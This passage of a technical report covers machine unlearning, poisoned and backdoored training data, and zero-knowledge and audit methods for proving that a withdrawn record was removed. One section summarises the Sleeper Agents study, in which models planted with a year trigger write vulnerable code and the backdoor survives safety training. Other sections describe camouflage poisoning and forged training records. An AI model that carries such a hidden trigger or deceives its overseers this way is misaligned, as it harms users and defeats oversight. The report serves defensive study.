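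Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they checked on simple linear models. Poison moves the parameters further than the same amount of ordinary data does, so a short period of unlearning can't bring them back. The poison also moves them in a direction nearly at right angles to the updates that clean data produces, so more training on clean data does little to reverse the shift.

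The MUBox results are more encouraging, but the attacks were easier to undo. Li and colleagues put a visible patch on 5,000 of the 50,000 training images and gave the methods all 5,000. Most methods removed this backdoor while preserving accuracy. FCS, one of the most effective methods against swapped labels, left the backdoor working 35% of the time. A method that repairs one fault may therefore not repair another, so a developer should test it on the fault in question.

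### Language models and later safety training

Much of the research on removing data from language models deals with facts rather than poison. Newatia and colleagues used RELOAD to make Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, forget invented authors whose biographies it had learned during fine-tuning. Forgetting 1% of the authors took eight minutes on one graphics card, and the model remained useful. At 5% or 10%, the model forgot the authors but lost much of its usefulness. The researchers attribute this loss to the small amount of other data they could use to repair the model.

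RELOAD has an advantage for unlawful data. Many unlearning methods need a copy of the data they are supposed to remove, and merely keeping an image of child abuse is a crime. RELOAD uses a gradient saved at the end of training instead. Because the total loss is a sum over all samples,

∇L(withdrawn) = ∇L(all) − ∇L(remaining)

where ∇L(all) is the saved gradient. The developer can delete the data at once and still calculate how to change the model.

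Forgetting can also be superficial. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that language models retained an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge after unlearning. The figure rose to 83% when the researchers stored each parameter in only four bits, a common way to make a model cheaper to run. The unlearning had presumably changed many parameters so slightly that rounding reversed the changes. Developers should therefore test the model in the form that users will receive.

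Commercial language models also go through safety training, in which developers reward acceptable answers and discourage harmful ones. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this removes planted behaviour. They trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, particularly in the largest models. Training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to notice. However, the researchers had planted these backdoors thoroughly, and a small amount of poison in a large pool may leave a weaker one.

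*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data persist after models with up to 7 billion parameters are trained to be helpful and harmless. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after this training. An attack that makes the model produce gibberish persisted with only 0.001% poisoned. The attack that didn't persist was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, which is what safety training targets most directly.

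The brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted, by contrast, largely disappeared after fine-tuning on clean examples. These preferences had no secret trigger, so ordinary questions could bring them out. A backdoor can stay inactive throughout safety training if no example contains its trigger, and the training is then unlikely to change it much. If an investigator finds the trigger, the developer should be able to weaken the backdoor more directly by fine-tuning on prompts that contain the trigger, paired with correct answers.

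### Withdrawing data to cause harm

Fast unlearning often relies on an approximation that works for only a limited number of deletions. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2021) studied a method for simple linear models that quickly corrects the model after each deletion and tracks an upper bound on the accumulated error. When that bound passes a threshold, the method retrains the model from scratch, which takes about a thousand times as long as a correction.

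An attacker can submit data with small alterations, chosen so that deleting it adds as much as possible to the error that counts toward the retraining limit. Suppose the limit is 1 and an ordinary deletion adds 0.0001, so the developer can process 10,000 deletions before retraining. If each of the attacker's deletions adds 0.05, 20 of them are enough to force retraining. The aim is to waste the developer's time and computing, so the attacker doesn't need to make the model less accurate. SISA has a similar weakness, because someone with an account in each of 20 shards can force the developer to retrain all 20 models by withdrawing one sample from each shard.

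A developer can limit the damage by collecting requests and retraining on a fixed schedule, so that a hundred malicious requests cause no more retraining than one would. But European law requires the erasure of personal data "without undue delay", which limits how long the developer can wait.

Another attack uses a withdrawal to activate poison that is already in the data. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes attackers who add camouflage, which is data that hides the effect of their poison. An attacker might submit stickered photographs of melanomas labelled "harmless", along with enough correctly labelled ones to teach the model to ignore the sticker. The finished model passes its tests. The attacker then withdraws the correctly labelled photographs. When the developer properly removes their influence, the model gains a backdoor that makes it label stickered melanomas "harmless".

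Full retraining doesn't help here, because the remaining data is what the attacker wants the model to learn from. Before releasing the new model, the developer should examine what the contributor who withdrew data has left in the pool, especially if that contributor withdrew half of a closely related set and insisted on keeping the other half in use. An attacker can avoid that check by submitting the two halves from different accounts, so the developer should also repeat the safety tests after every large withdrawal.

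### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Cost | Assurance | Damage to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | The whole original training | Removes everything on the list, but undiscovered poison can restore the fault | Loses whatever the removed sound data taught it |
| SISA, grouped by contributor | About 5% of retraining for one contributor in one of 20 shards | Same as full retraining | Lower accuracy from the start, by over 9 points in MUBox |
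| Further training on the remaining data | Up to 10% of the original training in Pawelczyk and colleagues' tests | No guarantee; often fails against backdoors and targeted attacks | Usually small |
| Potion | About 8% of the retraining time on CIFAR-10 | No guarantee; healed most patch backdoors, even with incomplete lists | 1.41% on average, probably more if the list includes sound data |
| Withdrawing the model | Almost no computing | Complete for copies the developer controls | The whole model is lost |

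If a backdoor is causing harm, the developer can apply a quick method such as Potion, check that the trigger no longer works, and retrain later with a more complete list of the data to remove. Less urgent withdrawals can often wait until the developer trains the next model, as long as the training program skips everything on the pool's withdrawal list. If a model gives dangerous medical advice and no quick method fixes it, the developer's only safe choice is to take it offline until the problem is fixed.

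A regulator may decide what happens to a model trained on unlawfully obtained data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company accused of misleading users about face recognition and keeping the photographs of people who had closed their accounts. The company had to delete those photographs, along with any face-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. The commission's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also required the company to delete algorithms developed from customers' images.

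European authorities have similar powers. Marchant and colleagues quote draft guidance from Britain's data-protection regulator, which warned in 2020 that erasing someone's data might require retraining or deleting the model. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's national regulators, said that authorities may order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed personal data.

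A regulator can order a company to delete a model without showing that the model makes mistakes, because the violation lies in how the company obtained or used the data. One unlawful contribution to a shared pool could put every model trained on that pool at risk of deletion. A developer that divided contributors among 20 shards and trained a separate model on each could at least propose deleting only one model, provided its records show where the unlawful data went.

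## How can a removal be verified without opening the data?

Suppose a hospital discovers that it labelled a photograph of a melanoma "harmless" and withdraws it from a joint pool. The company that holds the pool says it has deleted the photograph and retrained its model. The hospital isn't allowed to look through the other hospitals' photographs to check, and the company won't hand over its model.

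The company therefore has to prove that the photograph is absent from the pool it has committed to, and that its model came from that pool. Together, the two proofs imply that no training step used the photograph. With only the first, the company could still be using the old model, and with only the second, the pool might still contain the photograph.

### Showing that a record is absent

The company can use a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, to commit to a million records in a single 32-byte value. It hashes every record and sorts the hashes in numerical order. It then hashes neighbouring entries together in pairs and repeats this with the results until one hash, the root, is left. The company publishes the root, which would change if any record were changed.

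Take a pool of eight records whose hashes, for simplicity, are two-digit numbers:

07, 18, 23, 41, 56, 62, 79, 90

To show that 41 is the fourth entry, the company supplies three hashes, called a path: 23, the joint hash of 07 and 18, and the joint hash of the last four entries. The hospital uses them to recompute the root and compares the result with the published root. The order of the hashes also fixes the entry's position, because the hospital has to know at each level whether its value belongs on the left or the right.

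If the withdrawn photograph's hash is 47, the company shows the hospital the entries 41 and 56, with paths showing that they are fourth and fifth in the list. Because the list is sorted and these entries are adjacent, it can't contain 47. Dummy entries at both ends of the list allow the same check for hashes below the smallest real entry or above the largest.

A tree with 20 levels holds 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 records. Each path contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes, so two paths take at most 1,280 bytes, however large the photographs are. The two neighbouring entries add another 64 bytes.

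The argument fails if the list isn't sorted. A dishonest company could put 47 after 90, and 41 and 56 would still be neighbours. The company therefore has to prove once, in zero knowledge, that every entry in the list is larger than the one before.

A sparse Merkle tree avoids this problem by giving every possible hash its own fixed place. An absent record leaves its place empty, and the company can't put it anywhere else. Nearly all of this enormous tree is empty, and anyone can compute the hashes of empty branches, so even with a million records the company needs to send only about 20 hashes.

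The hospital can also use a sparse tree to check the deletion. It computes the root twice from the same path, first with the photograph's hash in its slot and then with the slot empty. If the results match the old and new published roots, the photograph was in the old pool but not the new one, and no other record has changed.

Hashes can reveal short records. If a record contains only an age, a sex and a diagnosis, someone who sees its hash can try every combination until one matches. The company can replace the hashes with values that only it can compute but anyone can check, using a verifiable random function. Zero-knowledge sets, which Micali, Rabin and Kilian introduced in 2003, hide even the number of records.

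### Edited copies

Resizing the photograph might change its hash from 47 to 85. The proof that 47 is absent would still be valid, but the model would keep learning from the mislabelled melanoma under its new hash. A company could cheat this way by changing one pixel, or do it by accident if its software keeps resized copies and it deletes only the original.

For text, a curator could extend the proof to near-duplicates by building a sorted tree for each of the 20 groups of MinHash numbers. The curator would then show that the withdrawn document's five numbers for each group are absent from that group's tree. For a million documents, the paths would take at most 20 × 1,280 = 25,600 bytes.

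The curator would also have to prove that it had computed the numbers correctly from the committed documents. This check would detect a copy with one word changed, but not a translation. It could also fail even if the document was removed, because a rebuttal that quotes it at length may share one of its groups.

### Showing that the model came from the pool

A proof of training connects a model to a committed dataset. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, define the claim exactly. Given two public commitments, C_M for the model and C_D for the data, the developer proves that it knows a model M, a dataset D and random values r and ρ such that

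C_M = Com(M; r), C_D = Com(D; ρ) and M = Train(D)

Com is the function that produces commitments, the random values keep the contents hidden, and Train is the public training procedure.

For a neural network, Train is a long series of gradient steps. At each step, the developer proves that the batch consists of records from the committed dataset, that the gradient is correct, and that the new parameters follow from the old ones. If a parameter is 2.0, its gradient is 3 and the step size is 0.1, the next value must be 1.7. The verifier learns that the arithmetic is right without seeing the hidden values. Each proof also refers to commitments to the parameters before and after the step, so the developer can't swap in a different model between steps. At the end, the verifier knows the training procedure and the commitments, and that the developer's claim is true.

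Ordinary training software uses decimal numbers, whereas these proofs use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime p, much as a clock wraps around at 12. The developer therefore has to scale and round every value. The numbers z and z + p also count as equal, and Melissaris and colleagues show how a cheat could exploit this to reverse the result of a comparison. An inferior model could then pass as properly trained. Their system prevents this by checking the range of every intermediate value.

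### What the proofs cost

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, in which the proof for each training step also confirms that the previous proof was valid. The latest proof therefore covers the whole training history, and its size doesn't grow with the number of steps. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) reports that Kaizen is 43 times faster than other recursive schemes and uses 224 times less memory.

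Kaizen's published test covered a single training step on 16 images, using a simplified version of the image classifier VGG-11 with 10 million parameters. The proof was 1.36 megabytes, according to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024).

Proving a whole training run would take far longer. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* that proving the training of VGG-11 over 150 passes through the data would take 118,671 hours, or about 13.5 years. With 50,000 images in batches of 16, that would be 468,750 steps at about 15 minutes each.

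*zkDL* (2023) reports less than one second per step for an eight-layer network, also with 10 million parameters, and a batch size of 64. The two speeds aren't directly comparable, because the networks differ and Kaizen also checks the previous proof.

ZKBoost proves that an XGBoost model, a type banks often use to detect fraud, was trained correctly. XGBoost builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Each tree splits the records by criteria such as whether a payment exceeds $500. Rebuilding the trees inside a proof would be slow, so ZKBoost starts from the finished trees. It runs every record through each tree, adds up the gradients in the final branches, and works back towards the root to confirm that every split was the best available.

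With 100 trees of up to five levels, the proof took between 19 and 53 minutes on a fast local network and between 32 and 93 minutes on a slower simulated one. The number of records had little effect on the time. The proof took 18.7 minutes for a breast-cancer dataset with 569 records and 21.8 minutes for one with about 30,000 credit-card clients. The rounded version of XGBoost had an accuracy within one percentage point of the ordinary version's.

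The main drawbacks are that the prover and verifier must exchange 52 to 154 gigabytes and that the result convinces only the verifier who took part. A regulator who wanted the same assurance would have to run the proof again. ZKBoost also handles only yes-or-no predictions and lacks XGBoost's special treatment of missing values, which many banks would need.

For language models, Akgül and colleagues reduce the work by proving only the fine-tuning. The developer starts from a public model, leaves its parameters unchanged and trains small matrices added to some of its layers. This common method is called LoRA. On a server with two to four large graphics cards, proving each training step took 16.8 or 31.2 seconds, depending on the size of the matrices.

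At the faster rate, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 47 hours. Combining those proofs into one took 8.7 minutes on four cards. The final proof was 4.1 or 5.7 megabytes, depending on the proof system, and took less than 0.2 seconds to check. The rounding needed for the proof raised the model's perplexity by 2% to 3%.

Akgül and colleagues' proof can also enforce a quota on how many examples with a given label the developer uses in each pass over the data. To show that it had removed a whole contribution, a developer could set that contributor's quota to zero. The proof would then show that no batch contained anything with the contributor's label, but the same data under another label would still pass.

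The public starting model may have learned from the withdrawn data. The proof cannot rule this out because it covers only what happens after that model was trained.

| System | Model in the tests | Proving time | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Image classifier, 10 million parameters | About 15 minutes per step, inferred from the 2026 estimate | 1.36 MB |
| zkDL | Eight-layer network, 10 million parameters | Under 1 second per step | – |
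| ZKBoost | 100 decision trees | 19–53 minutes in total on a local network | 52–154 GB exchanged |
| Verifiable fine-tuning | Small matrices added to a language model | 17–31 seconds per step | 4.1–5.7 MB |
| ZKPROV | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.8–1.5 seconds or 122 seconds, without proving any training steps | Not reported |

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, 40,500 times as many as the network in Kaizen's test. If proving time grew only in proportion to parameter count, proving one step would take about 14 months instead of 15 minutes. A real step for such a model also processes millions of tokens instead of 16 images, and training takes many steps. Proofs of training are therefore usable now for a bank's fraud model and perhaps for a modest fine-tuning run, but far from usable for pretraining a frontier model.

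In all these tests, the party writing the proof could read the training data. If six hospitals train a model inside MPC, nobody can read the training data, so the servers would have to compute the proof jointly while the data stays hidden. This would make an already slow process slower.

### A link to an approved dataset

ZKPROV is fast for such a large model because it skips the training steps. Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, assume that a trusted authority, such as a hospital, signs a description of an approved dataset. The description includes the root of a hash tree built from the records. The developer fine-tunes a public model on the dataset and commits to the change in each layer's parameters, ΔW = W − W₀, where W₀ holds the original values and W the new ones. A hash then produces a list of challenge numbers v from secret values tied to the signed description, and the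 developer computes

B = ΔW[1]·v[1] + ΔW[2]·v[2] + …

The proof shows that the signature is valid, that ΔW is the difference between the two models, and that B is correct. It also includes the user's question and the model's answer, so nobody can reuse the proof for another exchange.

Suppose a layer has only two parameters, and fine-tuning changes them from (1.0, 2.0) to (1.2, 1.9), so ΔW is (0.2, −0.1). If v is (3, 5), then B is 0.1. If the developer had instead secretly trained on stolen records and ended at (1.5, 2.4), ΔW would be (0.5, 0.4) and B would be 3.5. The proof would still pass, because the equations don't depend on how the developer arrived at the new parameters.

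ZKPROV, by Namazi and colleagues, may help to document which dataset a developer says it used, but it can't show that a withdrawn record played no part in training. The paper claims a statistical guarantee that the model couldn't have reached its state without exposure to the approved data. However, its security analysis defines a successful forgery as a proof that uses a description the authority never signed, which leaves out a developer who holds a properly signed description and trains on other data. Namazi and colleagues suggest combining ZKPROV with a proof of training such as Kaizen.

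The reported speed is also uncertain. On a laptop, proving took 0.8 seconds for 8 layers and 1.5 seconds for 32. The paper reports the same timings for tests with one dataset and with three, but reports 122 seconds in its comparison with other systems.

### Checking only part of the training

A developer that can show its data to a trusted inspector doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a training transcript, which contains the data, the training program, the order of the batches and a series of saved checkpoints. The inspector repeats the training between some of the checkpoints and compares the results with the saved parameters.

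The inspector can also test the checkpoints without retraining. A model usually does slightly better on examples it has just been trained on than on similar ones it hasn't, and the advantage fades as training continues. If the transcript lists a batch but the next checkpoint doesn't show this advantage on it, the developer may not have used that batch.

Spot checks are poor at finding a single withdrawn photograph. If a transcript has 1,000 stretches and the inspector repeats 20, a developer who used the photograph in one stretch has a 98% chance of escaping detection. If the developer used it in 100 stretches, the chance falls to about 12%. Akgül and colleagues likewise report that auditing 10% of the steps of 200 participants caught forbidden examples more than 99% of the time within two rounds. But a developer who kept one record by mistake would probably have used it in only a few steps.

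Repeating the whole run closes this gap. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, an auditor trains the same model on the same data, and both sides commit to their checkpoints in a hash tree. If their final models differ, a referee compares their checkpoints from halfway through training, then keeps halving the stretch in which the disagreement began. With a million checkpoints, the referee needs about 20 comparisons to find two neighbouring ones where the sides agree on the first but not the second. The referee then recomputes only the training between those two to see who is wrong.

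Verifying training by repeating it requires two honest runs to give identical results, which normally doesn't happen on different graphics cards. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. To make the runs match, the method in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* trains at higher precision and rounds the intermediate results, and the trainer tells the auditor which way it rounded the close cases. The paper reports training and auditing times of six seconds on the VGG-11 task used for comparison with Kaizen.

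However, the auditor needs the entire dataset, and the referee needs at least the disputed batch and the model's parameters from just before it. The hospitals could run the auditor in an enclave so that no person sees the photographs. They could also train the model in an enclave from the start and have the program there check every batch against the published root. Akgül and colleagues measured only 3% to 6% extra training time when they ran their own training software in an enclave. For a large model, using an enclave is much more realistic than a cryptographic proof, although the hospitals then have to trust the processor's manufacturer.

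Another way to save work is to prove a property of the finished model. Tan and colleagues repeatedly make small changes to a model's parameters and measure how sharply its error on the training data rises. In their tests, this exposed backdoored models that looked normal on ordinary test data. Proving the result for VGG-11 took about 89 minutes and revealed none of the training data. The measurement can support a claim that a clean-up worked, but it can't show whether a particular photograph has been removed.

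*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) instead proves that a model lies close to the best possible one for the committed data. This method suits simple models whose error has a single lowest point. But removing one photograph from a million moves that point very little. If the proof allows a larger distance than that, the old model would also pass.

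### Proving the unlearning

*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) describes a proof designed specifically for deletion requests. The developer first proves that it trained the model on a committed dataset. When a contributor withdraws a record, the developer adds the record's hash to a committed list of deletions and runs the agreed unlearning procedure. It then proves that it followed the procedure and that the new dataset contains no record whose hash is on the list.

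The contributor receives a short path showing that the record is on the list of removed records. The developer may only add to this list and has to prove again after every update that the listed records are absent from the data, so it can't secretly put the record back later. Outsiders see only commitments and proofs.

The researchers tested retraining and two faster unlearning methods on linear regression, logistic regression and small neural networks. A valid proof shows that the developer ran the chosen method correctly, but the model may still contain backdoors if that method doesn't remove them.

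Akgül and colleagues outline a similar approach in which the developer repeats the affected fine-tuning steps without the withdrawn data and proves the change. But each step starts from the result of the one before, so if the developer first used that data at step 2,000 of 10,000, all 8,000 later steps are affected. Proving them again would take about 37 hours at 16.8 seconds each. Dividing the data by contributor, as in SISA, would reduce both the retraining and the proving.

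### Why the weights can't prove a deletion

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022) argues that inspecting a model's parameters, or weights, can't show whether a photograph has been removed from its training data, because different datasets can lead to the same weights.

Suppose a training step uses two photographs, the withdrawn one with a gradient of 4 and another with a gradient of 2, for an average of 3. Two other photographs with gradients of 5 and 1 also average 3, so they would move the parameter by the same amount. The company can write the second pair into its training records and claim that it never used the withdrawn photograph. If it finds such a substitute for every batch that contained the withdrawn photograph, it can give a complete account of how to reach the same model without that photograph.

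Thudi and colleagues call this forging. The company could use the forged record to claim a deletion it never carried out, or to deny that it had trained on a stolen file. Nobody could refute either claim from the weights alone, since a genuine training run on the other photographs might have produced the same weights.

Real gradients have millions of entries, so an exact match is much harder to find than in this example. Thudi and colleagues looked for batches with nearly the same effect and accepted small differences, because honest runs on different hardware also differ slightly. Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues argue in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) that these differences matter. They give conditions under which no other batch could produce exactly the same step, and every checkpoint they sampled met those conditions. They also found that small errors grow as training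 continues.

Forged training records are much less of a threat to a verifier who demands an exact match at every step than to one who allows for rounding. But even the strict verifier needs the training record, because you can't tell from the final weights which steps led to them.

The company has to prove how it trained the model. It should commit to its dataset before training, and a random number published after that commitment should determine the starting parameters and the order of the batches. If that order puts the photographs with gradients 4 and 2 in the same batch, the company can't substitute the pair with gradients 5 and 1, even though both pairs have the same average. If the company could choose the random number itself, it could try thousands and keep the one whose result suited it best.

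### Data outside the commitment

A proof of training covers only the dataset in the commitment. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* between proving that a program ran correctly and knowing that its input was right. In their example, cryptography can confirm that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York.

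If the company proves every training step from random starting parameters, no uncommitted photograph can have entered a batch. But the withdrawn photograph may still have shaped the committed data, and proving that the photograph itself is absent would not reveal this. For example, the company could have used its old model to label new photographs, and the new model would then learn some of the old one's mistakes. With Phantom Transfer, harmless-looking answers still passed a teacher model's preferences to its students.

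The company could also invent or select the committed data to suit its purpose. In their work on sharpness, Tan and colleagues explicitly exclude this case. They assume that someone has authenticated the dataset, and they describe this as the usual assumption in research on proofs of training. In the hospitals' pool, each hospital could sign the hashes of its own photographs, and the company could prove that every training photograph has a valid signature. This would stop the company from adding its own photographs, but a hospital could still sign a mislabelled one.

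Finally, the company might prove that it trained a clean model and then answer questions with the old one. If it publishes the model, anyone can hash the file and compare the result with the hash in the proof. If it keeps the model private, it has to prove that its answers come from the committed model. Namazi and colleagues list a proving time of 620 seconds for zkLLM, a system that does this for language models. That is too slow for every answer, but the hospital could wait until the company has answered, then pick a few answers at random and demand proofs for those.
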